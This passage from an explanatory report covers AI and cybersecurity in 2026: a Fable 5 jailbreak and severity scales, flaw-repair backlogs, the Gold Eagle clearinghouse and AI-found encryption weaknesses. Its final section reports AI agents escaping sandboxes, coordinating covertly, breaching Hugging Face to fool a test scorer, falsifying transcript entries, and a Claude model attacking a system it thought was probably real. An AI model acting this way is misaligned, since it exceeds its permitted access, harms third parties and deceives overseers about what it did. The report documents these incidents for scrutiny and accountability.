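Moussouris had warned that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she said this had happened. She said large organisations might get Mythos, but most organisations that need help would never qualify and would have to put up with the filter. She also expected other American developers to tighten their own filters to avoid similar treatment.

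The filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test. For flaws as simple as these, the filter therefore does little to hinder either attackers or defenders. It matters more on hard problems, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8, because it withholds more help from both groups. The strongest argument for the filter is that the technique might reveal more on harder code, a possibility Anthropic's tests did not rule out.

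### How severe was it?

The parties had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been discussing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

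Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The published accounts are detailed enough for a rough assessment of Amazon's jailbreak, and they support two quite different readings:

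| Criterion | Case for a low score | Case for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what it adds to existing tools | Zero, since weaker models found the same flaws | Above zero if it also works on flaws that only Mythos can find |
| Breadth: how many tasks or targets it works on | It helped to find and repair flaws, and did not unlock hacking in general | It worked on several flaws and might work on most code |
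| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort an attack takes | The researchers needed several manual steps | It needed no skill at prompting, and in one case the model wrote attack code |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get the technique | Amazon reported it privately | Anyone might stumble on such an ordinary request |

Anthropic would presumably find no capability gain and score the jailbreak CJS-0, which the evidence in Amazon's report supports. An official who believed the technique gave access to more of Mythos's abilities would give at least a small score for capability gain. The other three criteria would then count, and their high scores could raise the total well above informational, so a small disagreement about capability gain can lead to a large disagreement about severity.

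Scores on the remaining criteria can change quickly too. Discoverability was arguably low on 11 June, when Amazon and a few others knew the technique. By 15 June Moussouris had described it publicly, and public techniques get the full score. The draft also lets assessors raise the final level if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix. Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this one in order to show that it was harmless, but under that rule the argument could count towards a higher level.

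Anthropic drafted its scale after its own dispute, and the scale gives most weight to the criterion on which the company had the strongest case, though that doesn't make the weighting wrong. On 26 June, before Anthropic had published its criteria, CNAS proposed a scale that also considers whether a jailbreak unlocks abilities people can already get elsewhere. CNAS would add depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during an agent's long task. It would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decided what to do. This division of work is sensible because a developer has an obvious reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low scores.

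Developers have adopted the idea only provisionally. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It has four very similar criteria, each scored from zero to three, and also treats capability gain as the most important. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the framework in the meantime. Under the Forum's version, a company should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through its ordinary policies.

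### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It also promised to provide computing power for government testing and research, share early copies of its threat reports, and join the software-flaw clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

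These promises could ease the shortage of computing power at CAISI, though they also make the testers more dependent on a company they test. The promises are voluntary, but Anthropic had strong reasons to make them. It had filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the controls would discourage other companies from being open with the government about their models.

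Anthropic also opened a channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that help people hack with Fable 5, and set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The HackerOne programme pays nothing for reports, but its terms are otherwise generous. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

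Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is much more restrictive. Researchers must apply to join and need Anthropic's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had shut down a model over hacking, not biology. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and both authors want companies to open up their reporting channels, but their explanation fits the timing.

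### What each party did not know

Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his call to lead to export controls, though they think he was almost certainly aware of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. He had expressed concern about every leading model, but the government acted against only one company.

Officials knew that Amazon had got past a safeguard, but they had about a day to judge how much that mattered. Mythos was believed to be more capable than other models, but that didn't establish whether this jailbreak had released any of the extra capability. To find out, officials needed a comparison with other models on the same code. According to Anthropic's announcement, the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks.

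Anthropic had seen Amazon's report by the evening of 12 June, but it was guessing that the report was what worried the government. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, and the company said officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Anthropic did not know what the other companies had told the officials. Semafor later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the evidence behind this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic might have been able to look for the group in its records of Fable 5's use, but a spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

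## Who repairs the software flaws that AI models find?

The government restricted Fable 5 because attackers might use it to find flaws in software. Defenders were already finding flaws with a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, much faster than anyone could fix them. Software vendors are responsible for repairs, as are the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, which provide much of the code that the internet depends on. By late May 2026, these maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

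### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. In a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), it explained that no AI company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

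Withholding the model could protect the public only for a while, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The head start may have been shorter than Anthropic hoped. Aspen Digital cites an estimate by UK AISI that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was only four to seven months behind the frontier in June.

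The roughly 50 initial partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic chose companies and projects whose software many others rely on, so that one repair would protect a large number of people. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare that had few members in the first group. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people.

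It is less clear which government agencies could use the model. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had briefed senior officials across the US government, including at CISA and CAISI. CISA could learn from a briefing that power companies were in danger, but it would need access to the model to look for flaws in their software. Intelligence agencies did work with Mythos in the exercise that found flaws in classified systems.

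Partners at first worked under strict confidentiality rules, which they had requested because they feared that details of their findings would help attackers. Tews (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Can’t Wait for Washington*, reports that by May Anthropic considered this secrecy more dangerous than sharing. The company changed the rules to let partners tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the public what they had found, within the usual limits of coordinated disclosure. The change addresses much of Josh Gottheimer's complaint about contracts that stop organisations from warning others.

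### From 23,019 findings to 75 repairs

In their first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, the two most severe grades. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. But partners generally keep the details private until users have installed the fixes, so outsiders can learn little from these totals.

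Anthropic published much fuller figures for open-source software. It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects over several months, and on 22 May it reported these results:

| Stage | Flaws | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Checked, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 | Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
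| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 | The same |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or security firms where possible, otherwise Claude |
| Reported flaws since repaired | 75 | Public notices and Claude's own search for patches |

Only about 9% of the model's findings that the firms examined were false alarms. Another 28% were real flaws but less serious than the model had rated them. European agencies had similar results with different models and projects. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review of 27 software projects in which maintainers judged 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

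Anthropic used the same checks to estimate how many serious flaws it had found in total. The firms confirmed 62.4% of the findings they examined as high or critical. Applying that rate to all 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical gives about 3,870, which Anthropic reports as "nearly 3,900". This assumes that the same share of the 4,450 unchecked findings are serious. If the firms began with the most convincing cases, and only 40% of the rest are serious, the total would be about 2,870. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, some of which may be more serious than their ratings.

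In the later figures, 1,587 flaws were confirmed as real, and 1,094 of those were high or critical. Aspen Digital mistakenly gives 1,587 as the number of confirmed high or critical flaws. Anthropic also sent 1,129 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked to see them straight away, including 175 that the model rated high or critical. The 530 reported flaws are therefore not simply a subset of the 1,094, and as many as a third of the 530 may depend on the model's own rating.

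Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. It was therefore responsible for part of the delay, though some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Aspen Digital notes that the company did not release the data behind its figures, so outsiders have to take most of them on trust.

### Why repair takes longer

Finding a flaw now takes a model and some computing power, but people still have to confirm it, write a patch and make sure the patch doesn't break anything else. Mythos Preview found that an attacker could forge security certificates accepted by wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use, and so make a fake bank website look genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a hasty patch could have cut many devices off from the sites they need.

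Suppose two volunteers maintain a library in their evenings and can repair three serious flaws a week, or about 39 in 90 days. If somebody uses a model to find 100 such flaws in the library and reports them all at once, about 61 will still be open at the usual 90-day deadline for publication. The finder must then either publish unfixed flaws or keep waiting while other people find them too. Using a better model to find another 100 would make the backlog longer.

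Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If this average covers only finished repairs, it is probably too low, because the hardest repairs would still have been unfinished. The company gave three reasons for having so few patches to report: most of the 90-day periods had not ended, it might have missed patches released without a public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. Many maintainers were also dealing with a flood of worthless AI-generated reports from other people.

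Vendors with paid staff can move faster. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had with a weaker model in an earlier version. Customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these businesses were faster largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer to accept a stranger's report.

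AI can also write patches for the flaws it finds, and the US government paid for research on this before Mythos existed. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The results showed that automatic repair can work, but the patches only had to pass the organisers' tests, while a patch to software in use becomes code that someone has to maintain for years.

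The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in that competition, now works with OpenAI to run Patch the Planet, a programme that finds flaws in open-source projects and offers the maintainers patches. On 25 October, the programme's public dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Of these, 679 had a patch, and maintainers had accepted 466 of the patches. The findings vary in seriousness, so the numbers are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. But five months later, and with AI writing patches, repairs were still well behind discoveries.

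Trail of Bits also looked for regressions, changes that break something that used to work. It found 21 in a little over 130 proposed changes that maintainers had already accepted, or about one for every six. Sixteen affected what the software did, one made it slower, and four caused trouble when programmers built or tested it. The firm said none had weakened a security protection. The review was internal and didn't compare these patches with ones written by people, so it can't show whether AI does worse. Still, it gives maintainers a good reason to spend time reading each patch closely.

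Users then have to install the patch. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to resolve a flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are exploiting has risen from 32 to 43 days. When attackers exploit a flaw, they now start on average less than a day after its publication.

### How Gold Eagle works

The government's main contribution is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it launched on 14 July 2026. Executive Order 14409, which also set up early access to new models, required the Treasury and CISA to create it with the White House's cyber office. The Pentagon also takes part, according to CNN's Hadas Gold in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. An official told reporters that Gold Eagle was meant to prevent duplicated work on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws were most urgent and fix them. The White House would not name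 the companies involved.

CISA already had a system for coordinated disclosure, VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University designed. ExecutiveGov explains how Gold Eagle works with VINCE. Suppose three security firms use AI to find the same flaw in software that controls water pumps, and all report it to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and recognises that the reports match. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, where CISA, the finders and the vendor can work out a fix and agree when to publish it. Companies can still report flaws directly to the vendor, since CISA describes Gold Eagle as an addition to existing practice.

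This would spare the vendor from reading the same report three times, but someone would still have to write the fix. The administration has published few details of how the clearinghouse checks patches or sets priorities. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in choosing which flaws to fix first. Aspen Digital welcomed the programme but doubted that it would help organisations that learn of a flaw and cannot afford to fix it. It also said Gold Eagle might duplicate several private efforts to scan and patch open-source code, including Patch the Planet.

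### Should the government coordinate repairs?

Some critics think a federal clearinghouse is a mistake in principle. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, points to Automated Indicator Sharing, an older federal programme for exchanging signs of cyber-attacks. Its membership fell by 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants by 2024. One private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. The group argues that companies stayed away because the government failed to give them timely and useful information, and it expects the same of a clearinghouse for flaws.

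The comparison is imperfect because the older programme sent recipients lists of suspicious addresses and files, often with too little context to act on, whereas a flaw report can go straight to someone who can fix the flaw. But the older programme's record shows that companies won't use a government channel just because it exists.

The Internet Governance Project would rather give powerful models to many defenders and leave disclosure to companies and maintainers, who have an interest in protecting their own systems. Tews, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also wants industry to lead. She points out that Anthropic revised Glasswing's confidentiality rules within weeks, and thinks a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments. She thinks the government should learn from programmes like Glasswing, set minimum standards and fill gaps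 that companies can't or won't fill.

Both treat Glasswing as proof that this approach works. It is fairly good evidence that the approach works for partners that own their code, but the open-source results are much weaker support. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same free library, so each has a reason to let another pay for the repairs. A small water company may badly want to protect itself but have nobody on its staff who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

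Supporters of public action focus on these cases. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to act as a clearinghouse and Congress to fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also asks Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough checks of government and civilian networks. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of AI tools for critical infrastructure, with tested examples and training. It warns that giving models to people who can't check the results would produce "noise without signal".

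Public agencies can do some of this work when they have the models. OpenAI has given its cybersecurity models to NATO's communications agency, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. It says ENISA used them to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all of which now have published fixes. A Polish government team found six flaws in MikroTik router software and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. These numbers are small compared with Anthropic's, but the flaws were repaired.

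The evidence for publicly funding repairs is stronger than the evidence for a public clearinghouse. Merging duplicate reports saves maintainers time, and the government may know which flaws attackers are using. But the figures from Glasswing and Patch the Planet show a shortage of people to write, check and install fixes. Grants to maintainers would address that shortage more directly than a clearinghouse would.

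### OpenAI's proposals

While Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a small group, OpenAI had argued since April for giving its own models to a wide range of vetted defenders, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. In October, OpenAI made two more sets of proposals, one on handling particularly dangerous flaws and the other on what governments should do.

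The plan for dangerous flaws came out of a two-month effort to repair PHP, a programming language behind a large number of websites. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes the five stages that OpenAI proposes:

1. The maintainers, the finders and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, and use AI to look for ways around it.
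2. Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting companies, get early warning so that they can prepare.
3. The group brings in the government. For PHP this meant the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's cyber office, CISA and foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes advice and keeps helping people to install it.

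Maintainers make the final decision about who is told of a flaw early. OpenAI suggests they consider how many people an organisation protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain as more organisations are told. If each one independently has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the risk of a leak is 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200.

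OpenAI left some difficult questions open, including how long the secret period should last and who should fix old versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to break into their own systems and patch them after losing administrative access. It suggested that a permanent service might eventually scan the whole internet and either warn the owners of vulnerable sites or repair the sites itself. That could help small organisations that never install updates. But a service able to change software on millions of computers would be a very attractive target for attackers, and one bad patch could cause a very large failure.

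On 21 October OpenAI published a blueprint for governments, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage before attackers catch up. OpenAI wants governments to require everyone who develops, hosts or uses frontier models to secure the systems they control. It also wants public investment in neglected maintenance and in the ability to recover from attacks.

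Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* that in September OpenAI promised essential services subsidised access to its tools. According to Exame, OpenAI is offering six months' use of the tools, not cash. A water company could use them to find flaws, but it would still have to pay someone to act on the results, and it might have to pay OpenAI after six months.

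### Flaws in encryption

In late 2026 AI companies reported a kind of weakness that no maintainer can patch. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without a secret key. A maintainer can correct a faulty line of code, but if someone finds a quicker way to solve the underlying problem, every website, phone and chip that relies on it eventually needs a different encryption method.

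Engineers were already replacing the most common cryptographic methods, RSA and elliptic curves, because a large quantum computer could break them. NIST published replacements in 2024, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, produced with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that one of the papers describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards that is, in theory, faster than any known before.

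The new method is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses. For example, a method that needs a million times n steps is faster than one that needs n² steps only when n is above a million. A group of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, calculated that Anthropic's attack on the real standards would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. They expected improvements, but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Anthropic agreed that there was no practical danger, though it said the result had somewhat lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice.

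Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. This gave experts time to check the work, but rumours also spread, and over the last weekend before release people speculated online that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A short early statement that no system in use was in danger might have prevented much of this without revealing the method.

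Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had privately disclosed potentially more serious discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies and the companies jointly judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The White House repeated this the next day, according to CNA.

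But the NSA also issued its own statement, calling the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" and telling operators of classified and military systems to move to the new standards faster. One security executive, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thought the two statements addressed different questions. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once it has a good enough method. So an attack that is too slow or expensive to use widely now could still threaten a military secret that must be kept for 20 years, even if it poses no danger to a shopper's card payment.

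This reading is plausible, but few people outside the government and the companies can test it. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* against confusing the secret discoveries with Anthropic's published work on lattices. He understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but this statement appears to refer to the lattice papers, and NIST said nothing clear about the secret findings.

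Others have tried to guess the answer from official advice. The NSA told operators to remove several cryptographic methods that are not approved for classified and military systems, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the list that someone may have found an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him much the same about one of these curves, P-256. He cautioned that cryptographers call a method "broken" long before anyone can use the attack to read messages. These reports remain unconfirmed, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

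Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws, because replacing an encryption method takes years and a published attack would work in the meantime. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call to hurry. An order from June already requires federal agencies to replace the encryption in their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on what the encryption does, and in the rest by 2035. NIST now plans to bring forward the dates for abandoning the older methods. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement will itself knock out important systems. A hospital or town council that can afford to replace only some of its equipment has little basis for choosing where to start if it doesn't know which methods are affected.

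## Who finds out when a company's AI agents break into other systems?

The company that runs an AI agent is usually best placed to notice when the agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because it holds the agent's logs. In 2026, however, companies often took weeks or months to notice, and several victims learned of the break-in only when the company told them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed or confirmed break-ins by their own models that year. Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, detected its attacker itself. Its disclosure led to reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic that uncovered other cases.

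### Five cases and when they came to light

All dates in the table are in 2026. For the Medicare case, 18 June is the date of the break-in in American time (19 June in Australia), and 10 September is the date of OpenAI's email in Australian time. Dashes mark missing information.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | When the victim or government heard from the company | When the public learned |
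|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
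| Meta | — | — | — | — | 5 August |
| Google | May | — | — | — | September, when Google confirmed a case after a press report |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company searched 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that their targets were simulated. The models could in fact reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments.

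In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was probably real but carried on. Another model stopped after concluding that its target was not part of the exercise.

O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic admitted that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts. PyPI, the public library of Python software, did catch one part of the activity. Its security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded it, but by then 15 real systems had run it. PyPI could recognise the package as malicious without knowing that it came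 from an AI company's test.

Meta disclosed its case six days after Anthropic. A company probably loses less by admitting a break-in when its rivals have just admitted theirs. Google, by contrast, confirmed its case after journalists had reported it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions that Google's model Gemini had got into several systems by guessing login details.

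Government testers run the same risk. UK AISI reported in August that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its tests. Its testers, like the companies', may give hacking tasks to models with reduced safeguards, so moving the tests into a public institute would not make the agents safer. The institute has less reason to hide a break-in because it has no product to protect, but it would also have to report its own break-ins.

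### How Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the same attack

OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions for two months before they reached Hugging Face. The company ran them in sandboxes, sealed-off computers that could reach only a few services, including an internal store of software packages. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI says that agents in training began using this store in May to leave notes for one another. By 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.

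In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained control of the package store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and the next day staff found that agents had given themselves administrator powers. Staff shut the store down, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. But the leaders in charge of incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

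Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

On 8 July agents found another way onto the internet. They came across Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on its servers. Between 11 and 13 July they took more credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

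Hugging Face caught the AI agents with a monitoring system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack run from start to finish by AI agents, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model was responsible or who was running it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

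Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. The company instead used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Katie Moussouris had complained that Fable 5's new filter would slow down defenders, and Hugging Face had much the same problem while responding to an emergency.

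OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

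OpenAI had the agents' files and Hugging Face had the record of the damage. Once the two companies shared what they had, they needed only a day to connect the evidence. If either had kept quiet, it would probably have taken much longer, though Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name alone.

On 21 July, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to the later technical report, the alert that started OpenAI's response concerned different activity, and it came six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Many readers would have thought that OpenAI caught the attack,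 because its 21 July announcement said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026).

### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine some of the agents' records. Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its model for free in their analysis, a benefit they value at about $400,000. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the place where agents exchanged messages. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

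The records showed that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

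Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, OpenAI had said only that the agents were after the test's solutions. Each task in the test, ExploitGym, tells an agent to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

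At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another, which makes the logs less trustworthy. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators also looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out. A company that relies on its agents' transcripts to discover a break-in therefore needs other records that the agents cannot change.

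OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators checked whether the selection was reasonably complete. They took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent whose transcript they had. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check was sensible, but it relied on messages that OpenAI had also supplied.

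The terms also limited the investigation. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, how well the safeguards worked, how much damage the attack did or how well OpenAI had investigated it. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The evidence for OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed in May and June therefore comes largely from the company itself and from advisers it hired, such as the security firm CrowdStrike.

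OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They say it had not, apart from the cuts they noted. One of those cuts removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did. The investigators could not run the model themselves, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

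The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. The model made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require complete transcripts and interviews with staff, much of which OpenAI provided. Investigators would also need to run every model involved and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Ideally, they would retrain a model without some of that data to see what changed. Even without full access, the outsiders established how many agents took part and what the agents were trying to do. They could not tell whether OpenAI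 should have stopped the agents sooner, which is the question that matters most to a court.

### The 84 days before OpenAI told Australia

The Medicare case was much smaller, and OpenAI handled it worse. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It read some non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and an official briefing in September said the same.

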